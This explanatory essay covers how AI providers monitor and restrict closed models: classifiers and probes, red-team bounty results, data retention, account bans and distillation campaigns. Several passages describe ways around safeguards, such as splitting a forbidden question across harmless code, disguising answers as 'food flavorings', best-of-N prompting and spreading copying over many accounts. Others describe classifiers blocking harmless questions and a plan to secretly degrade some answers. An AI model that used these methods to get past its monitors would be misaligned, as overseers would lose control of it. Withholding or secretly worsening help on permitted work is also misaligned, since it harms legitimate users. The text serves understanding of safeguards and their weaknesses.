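# Monitoring closed AI models at the point of use, and its limits against insiders and the company in control

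## What it means to control a model at the point of use

A company that develops a large AI model can keep it on its own servers and let other people use it over the internet. The company can then decide who gets an account, screen requests, keep records and shut out users who break its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their most capable models this way, and writers on AI policy have argued since at least 2018 that the arrangement could limit misuse.

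A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run or retrain the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek v3. These are called open-weight models. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through a service.

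Not everyone can run a model whose weights are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. But a person who has the hardware can run the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot take the copy back. With a closed model, the company can monitor requests, slow them down and block a user at any time. For any given capability, this advantage may last only until open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

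The provider is the company that holds the model's weights and runs the service. Its customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Many customers are deployers, businesses that use the API to build products for their own users. The usage layer, or wrapper, is everything between a user and a closed model that vets, filters, logs, limits or cuts off use.

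### The path of a request

Suppose a small firm sells a homework app that runs on a provider's API, and a pupil types in a question about yeast.

The question goes first to the firm's own software. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make users log in, to consider asking for a credit card or identity card, to limit the length of questions and answers, and to run text through a moderation filter. The app may also rewrite the question. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a mathematics chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The developer's code inserted each question into a template of sample questions and answers. One sample answer declined a question about a presidential election, because the developer hoped the model would then answer only mathematics questions. So before the provider receives anything, the deployer has seen the pupil's question,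 may have changed it, and could have refused or recorded it.

The app can attach a safety identifier, a scrambled form of the pupil's user name that lets the provider tell one end user from another without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it. If OpenAI acts against suspected hacking and has no identifier, it may suspend the deployer's whole organisation.

When a request reaches the provider's servers, the provider checks the customer's account. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) describe how the provider authenticates the customer, checks what the customer is authorized to use, processes the request and returns a response. If the account is closed, the provider rejects the request at the account check. Some record of the request probably exists by this stage even if nobody at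 the provider is looking for misuse, because providers charge by use and have to count transactions to bill customers. The provider can also see the request's time, size and originating network address.

Next comes a classifier, a smaller model or probe that scores requests, answers or internal activity for signs of forbidden use. A low score lets the question through. After a high one the provider has several options:

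- It can hold the answer back. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a delay during which the company runs further checks; if the request fails them, the user receives no text at all.
- It can stop the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a task that the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flag will simply stop if it came through the API, while a user of ChatGPT may get a chance to review the flagged action.
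- It can send the request elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that when a classifier on its model Claude Fable 5 fires on a biology request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

Such a classifier could well have flagged the yeast question. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a reply from the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

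If the question passes, the model generates a reply or a refusal. A filter then checks the reply and can cut it off after it has begun to appear on the pupil's screen. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its cloud, evaluates both the prompt and the reply in real time and filters them against set thresholds.

After an exchange, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain the question, the answer and the classifier's scores. Some customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Even then, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a scan suggests child sexual abuse. If Microsoft sees signs of recurring abuse, it may send a sample of the customer's exchanges to automated review and, where necessary, to human reviewers. These reviewers are employees who retrieve flagged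 exchanges by request number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning email. It cuts off the organisation's access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

The company that develops a model need not be the one that monitors its use. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models and states that prompts and replies on its service are not available to OpenAI. For customers who buy a model there, Microsoft acts as the provider, and the relevant usage layer is Microsoft's.

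### Where the usage layer ends

A safeguard can be treated as part of the usage layer if it acts on requests, answers or accounts, and if engineers could remove it without changing the weights. Log-in rules, quotas, classifiers and account bans all meet this test. So does a probe that reads the model's internal activity, because engineers can detach it. Refusals that come from training and the security around the weights do not.

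A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, so a stolen copy has it as well as the official service. It stops a casual user who asks outright, but retraining can remove it. Shevlane objects to publishing the weights of a carefully built model because users can then train the precautions out. Keeping the weights closed does not fully prevent this, since some providers let customers fine-tune (partly retrain) a closed model through the API. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm.

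A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself can look alike to the customer. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes them, but both reach the customer's software under the label "refusal"; a separate field names the classifier responsible. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who can reach the model without going through the classifiers. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5, which went on public sale in June, is based on Mythos and, according to Understanding AI, would have the same hacking capabilities without its safeguards. The dangerous ability is therefore still in the weights, and Anthropic relies on the safeguards to keep customers from using it.

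Weight security means preventing theft of the model's weights. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* lists encrypted model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and tighter access controls among OpenAI's measures for Astra. The usage layer depends completely on this security, because a thief who gets the weights can run the model on other machines, with no classifier or log. Weight security does not stop a paying customer who asks for harmful help, because that customer doesn't need the weights. It also does not stop an employee whose job requires access to them.

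A customer can steal a model without breaking in, by sending it a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is known as model stealing or distillation. Encryption doesn't help because the file never leaves the server, so the defence has to come from the usage layer. Shevlane suggested quotas on queries. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it now has classifiers for distillation.

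Developers use all of these safeguards together, expecting one to catch what another misses. This strategy, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth, works only against someone who has to get through every layer.

### From central access licensing to structured access

The idea of governing AI by offering it as a service is older than today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how criminals and hostile states might use the technology, grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Two of its 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were then at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. An appendix proposed studying "central access licensing", in which users would reach a capability at a central location, such as a group of secure data centres, under terms and conditions, while the underlying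 code stayed private. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The security advantage was that a provider could limit the speed of use, which might make mass automated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) uneconomic, and could take legal action against customers who broke the terms.

The same passage warns that concentrating AI services in a few organisations might increase the danger of malicious use at those organisations, both by insiders and by people acting with the organisation's approval. Some of the workshop's participants thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The survey left out that larger question because it covered only direct malicious use, but it listed how a user could determine whether a service provider is malicious as an open problem.

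Two years later, providers still exercised little control over how customers used their services. Javadi and colleagues found that customers could sign up for face recognition and similar services in a few clicks. There were a few technical limits. Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in one image. Javadi and colleagues proposed that providers look for patterns in use, such as a volume of face-recognition requests that might indicate surveillance of a whole population. They cautioned that such patterns indicate possible misuse but rarely prove it.

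Shevlane, then at Oxford, stated the idea most fully and named it structured access. The developer controls how users interact with the AI system, aiming to prevent them from using it to do harm and from modifying or reproducing it to escape the restrictions. He observes that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A service can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

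Shevlane argues that no partial release of information would permit only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model without restriction, while users who could not supply it were unable to generate any text. Publication is also permanent, whereas a service can change its rules. With GPT-3, OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, prohibited others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, and it could revise those categories at any time.

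Shevlane's definition seems right about what a service can do that a download cannot, but both halves of it are about restraining the user. He recognised that the arrangement gives power to developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Those institutions would have to come from outside, because the interface does not supply them. The people Brundage and colleagues had warned about are on the developer's side of the interface, where the weights are available both as information and as a tool.

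### Four parties

Outside users, including deployers and their customers, can reach the model only through the usage layer. This layer can refuse their requests, monitor their activity and cut off their access, to the extent that it detects what they are doing.

Insiders are people whose jobs give them access to the weights, to unguarded models, or to the settings and logs of the usage layer. An unguarded model is a version without the usual refusals or filters, which developers keep for research and testing. Insiders include Microsoft's reviewers, who can open customers' flagged exchanges, and an engineer who sets the score at which a classifier blocks content. Insiders have rules to follow too, but these are their employer's rules for staff, and what they do may never pass through a classifier on the public service.

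The provider's leadership can order a change to the controls, so it doesn't need to get around them. Providers routinely adjust their controls, usually for good reasons. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company moved some requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and let the affected accounts regain access by joining a programme called Trusted Access. A leadership that can make an exception for a security researcher can also make one for somebody else, or for the company itself.

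A government can have power over a provider without having an account or a copy of the weights, because it can act on the company through legislation, contracts or orders. Shevlane compares regulating access to banning the sale of alcohol to minors, where the state tells a shop whom to turn away. A state with that kind of power might also tell a provider whom to serve and which restrictions to remove for them.

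The same control can be strict for one of these parties and trivial for another, so it helps to ask whom each control binds and who can switch it off. A quota on requests binds the customer, and the provider can lift it. Zero data retention binds the provider, but OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for it in a particular customer's case where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. OpenAI makes this decision and gives the customer written notice in advance.

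## How providers watch and restrict use

A provider can apply more controls as it learns more about a customer. At sign-up, it has a name and perhaps a stated purpose. Once the customer sends requests, the provider can count them and scan their contents, and after a few weeks it can review the account's past activity. The later controls rest on better evidence, but they require the provider to read and keep more of what its customers write.

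### Vetting and tiers of access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put one new model on sale as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, they have the same weights. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

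The extra classifiers on Fable 5 cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and work on building rival large models. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and show a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), they switch because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The API blocks flagged requests by default, but a deployer can opt in to the switch.

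Approved customers get the same model with some of these classifiers off. Mythos 5 partners work without the hacking classifiers. Anthropic planned a version for selected biology researchers with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the hacking classifiers still on, so that approval in one dangerous field would not give access to the other.

The programme for software defenders is called Project Glasswing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic had just expanded it from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries. The company adds partners in consultation with the US government and intends to let cybersecurity organisations apply. Anthropic's launch post describes the kinds of organisation that qualify but not how the company checks them. Security workers outside Glasswing have a lesser option, Opus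 4.8, through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic knows much less about its ordinary customers. In June, the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals off both models. The company had to suspend the models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Vetting happens before the first request, so it can consider who the applicant is but not what they later ask. The burden falls mostly on people who wait for access or never get it. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organisations have it. Applicants presumably also have to disclose more about themselves and their work than ordinary customers do. A mistake in vetting matters more than one at ordinary sign-up, because no hacking classifier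 screens the requests of a wrongly approved Glasswing partner. Anthropic would then depend largely on reviewing the partner's logs afterwards.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given period. It takes effect as soon as the account reaches the cap. The provider needs only a counter to enforce it, which costs almost nothing to run and doesn't require anyone to read messages. But because the counter measures only the amount of use, it can't be used to tell a busy programmer from an attacker.

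Providers set many of these limits because they are short of computing capacity. When Fable 5 returned to sale on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and required them to buy credits after that. Such caps still have some security value, because many attacks need repeated requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get around the model's safeguards. A software team can easily send a few hundred requests in ordinary work, so a cap loose enough to allow that work probably won't stop this attack. Caps should do more against distillation, which needs far more requests.

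### How a classifier learns what to block

In January 2025, Anthropic published the design behind its current classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed help at many steps and cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Getting one answer past the safeguards is therefore of limited use to that person, but a method that works every time effectively turns the public model into an unguarded one.

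Training the classifier starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The developers then translate and reword these, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They add harmless material from contractors so that the classifier also learns what to allow. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

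The 2025 system used an input classifier to check the request and an output classifier to check the answer as the model generated it. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users did not have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but the system could not retract text they had already seen.

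Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means having people attack it deliberately. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to that model's.

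In one report that at first looked like a success, the classifier had flagged the answer, but the surrounding software was delivering up to 128 more tokens after a flag instead of cutting the answer off immediately.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be used commercially. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. The human attackers who spent 3,000 hours on the prototype never faced this version, so we don't know how long it would have lasted against them.

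### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two ways around the older design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces, scatter them through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and ask the model to reassemble the question. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

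Such tricks make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. An attacker who succeeds may therefore receive poor help. The gap between the two lower scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find another attack that weakens the model less.

Their remedy was a single "exchange classifier" that read the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the older pair but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they screened exchanges with a check that needed little compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

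The final version uses a probe as the low-compute check. The probe computes a weighted sum of the internal numbers that the guarded model produces as it works, then converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the guarded model has already produced these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

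Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations can open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. A probe trained to predict the final label from the first word onward would give that shared opening a score of one half. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by concentrating the training penalty on the tokens where the probe gives the highest harm scores. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and raise its score later if the conversation turns harmful. They also average its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd word does not trigger it.

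In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table gives the results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. They count a success as "high-risk" if a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

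| System | Attack attempts | High-risk successes | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost column shows each system's cost relative to the others, not as a share of the cost of running the model. If the older design added about a quarter to the running cost, as it did in 2025, the final system would add a little under 1%, but this is a rough guess because the systems guarded different models. The final system's refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The system scored this traffic but did not act on the results.

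The saving in compute is the best-supported result here. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the column of successes suggests. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between three and four, so finding only one could partly be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also state that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere they define the term as a method that consistently works on a majority of questions, and the high-risk attack got answers to at least six.

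A bounty trial can show how much effort a particular group needed to find an attack, and it can compare systems if the group and the rules stay much the same, but it cannot show that no attack exists. Participants in the 2025 trial found no universal jailbreak, but later participants found four that got the older design in the table to answer every question. No one in the bounty found one for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These trials also do not show what share of real misuse a classifier catches, because nobody knows how many harmful requests are hidden in ordinary traffic.

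### Newer figures from Fable 5

Fable 5's hacking classifiers use the same two-stage design, with a probe in front of a separate model. In one test, Anthropic had Fable 5 attack known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code, and Fable 5 did not try to hide what it was doing. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic also built an automated attacker from an unguarded model and let it start again whenever a classifier blocked it. According to Anthropic, this attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5.

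The launch post also cites more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty work that found no universal jailbreak. The system card shows that most of this work was on a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. The private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

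Professional testers got further. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single hacking questions. About two days later, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

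These strong safeguards also caused false alarms for customers. Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% in the table, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers have a much broader scope. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. It deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

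Anthropic has several times changed how readily its safeguards block requests. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that it would interrupt routine coding more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a change in August cut blocks by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still off limits. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which followed a few weeks later, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

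That last comparison depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic defines it there as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless question inside the safety margin would not count, although the person who asked it still gets the weaker model. It would count in the more usual measure, the share of harmless exchanges that a classifier wrongly flags.

Users can at least see these blocks. Anthropic had planned to secretly give worse answers to requests about building rival models. As Understanding AI recounts, critics objected that academic researchers couldn't trust their own measurements of the model. A day after launch, Anthropic switched to downgrading answers openly. Without a notice, customers may never realize they got a worse answer, so they may not think to rephrase, complain or go to another company.

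### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. A second review then keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, though the 0.05% is close to the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured.

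| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 9.5 | about 5,000 | about 0.2% |
| After the second review | 8.6 | about 50 | about 15% |

The classifier reduces 10 million exchanges to about 5,000 flags and misses very few harmful ones. But only about one flag in 500 is a harmful exchange. If each flag took six minutes to read, a day's flags would take about 500 hours. The second review leaves fewer than 60, which one person could read in about six hours. It also misses roughly one more harmful exchange a day, so the two stages together catch 85.5% of them.

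This is why providers layer their checks, running the one that uses the least compute on all traffic and the slowest on very little of it. The arithmetic works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If it flags the same harmless chemistry homework, it will keep far more than 1% of the false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agree less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining a probe with a classifier works better for this reason.

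The same numbers limit how severely a provider can fairly respond to a single flag. Sending a question to a weaker model does little harm, so a company might accept doing that for 5,000 harmless exchanges a day. But if it closed the account after every flag, it would be punishing users for more than 500 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

### Reviewing an account over time

Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one flag. If the false positive rate is 0.05% and errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag and about a one in 50,000 chance of three or more. But errors are often not independent. A vaccine researcher may set off a biology classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so a reviewer has to look at what the flagged requests have in common as well as how many there are.

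Some misuse is visible only when a provider keeps old exchanges and analyses them together. In its explanation of the policy, Anthropic names state espionage and data extortion campaigns, where each request can look ordinary, and best-of-N attacks, which work by repeated guessing. This review comes later than a classifier's block, so the customer may already have received the help.

For this reason Anthropic required that all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, be stored for 30 days, including those that customers send through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also covers versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models. Automated systems scan the stored data. By default no employee can read it, but a small set of approved reviewers can open exchanges in cases such as an automated flag. Every access is recorded in a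 log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the data has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The rule overrode zero data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storage conflicted with their privacy obligations, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default. Anthropic has offered eligible businesses temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for internal applications while it introduces a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

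Under the replacement, a customer can keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure it controls, while Anthropic supplies the automated monitoring. According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the company had worked on it with more than 100 customers. This should suit a hospital that wants to keep patient records away from an AI company. It looks less suitable when the customer is the suspected abuser, because it would hold the evidence. During the temporary arrangement, real-time classifiers still check every request, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns that develop over time.

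### Warning, suspension and reporting

The mildest response to a flag is a notice that a weaker model has answered, which also warns the customer that the provider has detected something. Stronger responses need stronger evidence and usually take longer. OpenAI usually waits a week between warning a customer and cutting off access. This gives an innocent organisation time to find out which of its users caused the trouble, but it also gives an abuser another week to carry on. Short of closing an account, Anthropic reserves the right to respond to misuse by ending a customer's temporary zero data retention, which would bring back the stored record that a fuller review needs.

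Suspending one account doesn't stop others that may be using the same jailbreak, so providers also have to decide how quickly to repair the safeguard itself. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this decision with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, such as when someone is already using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

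Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to show the US government its reports on such threats before publishing them. It does not say whether the notices will name the customers involved.

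## What the controls cannot prevent among outside users

Determined users can defeat filters, as the bounty trials showed, and providers keep repairing the filters. But even a filter that nobody could trick would let some misuse through, because a provider can judge a request only by its text and a customer only by the activity that reaches its servers. The provider may also have promised not to keep a record of that activity. A user it turns away can often get similar help from another model.

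### The same request for good or harm

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Whether the email is criminal depends on who sends it and why, and the provider may never learn either.

The same problem arises in biology, where the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project would look for genes that these viruses use to shut down part of the host's immune defence. Such knowledge is equally useful for weakening a virus and for making one more dangerous. The classifiers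 did not block the work. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medicines as the stated goal. The biology classifier let most of that work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons and these compounds were new.

Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields a classifier cannot both allow beneficial uses and prevent harmful ones, because nobody can reliably tell what the user intends. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

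That means assessing the person rather than the request, but the person may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An honest scientist in such a programme could pass any interview about her intentions, so vetting has to consider the institution as well. In another of its cases, Anthropic became suspicious partly because an apparently civilian project was to take place at a military research institute.

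### Misuse spread over accounts and companies

Reviewing an account's history works best when one person uses the account and does most of their work there. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller, which passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have reached Anthropic under a legitimate customer's name.

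Some end users do not know whose model they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person.

A user can also divide a project among several providers. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the pictures. At least 25,000 people talked to the Claude characters in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

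The largest known campaigns of this kind aim to copy the models by distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reach it through resellers who open accounts in bulk, often with false identities and stolen cards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three of these laboratories of sending over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

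More disclosures followed. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. Anthropic's September review covered seven laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) gives the numbers for that campaign.

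| Source | Accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges or requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | up to February | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Music Business Worldwide, on the June letter | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
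| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| Infobae, on OpenAI | a group partly linked to Moonshot | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 |

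The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so their totals cannot be added together.

Limits on each account do less against copying than the total volume suggests, because the average account may send only a few requests. In the June letter's figures, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, fewer than a busy programmer might send. In the OpenAI campaign, they averaged about four requests each over two days. Some accounts were far busier, averaging around 850 exchanges each on Alibaba's peak day. A cap therefore raises the number of accounts a copier needs. To find a copying campaign, the provider has to compare accounts and look for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and synchronized timing.

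Spreading the work over several providers weakens those patterns too. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this so that no single provider can detect the whole campaign. The agencies want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to pool their evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about copying, but Anthropic told the senators that antitrust rules make this harder.

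These numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the accusation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would prove the most recent allegations. Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the Chinese researcher Tian Feng calls distillation common practice in the industry and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named in September as one of the seven laboratories.

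The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. That mistake doesn't refute the main claim, which several companies have made separately, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

### Where the provider keeps no record

Zero data retention prevents a provider from reviewing past exchanges. Anthropic found a platform that used it to hide what its users were asking. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and disguised their locations by routing their traffic through the United States.

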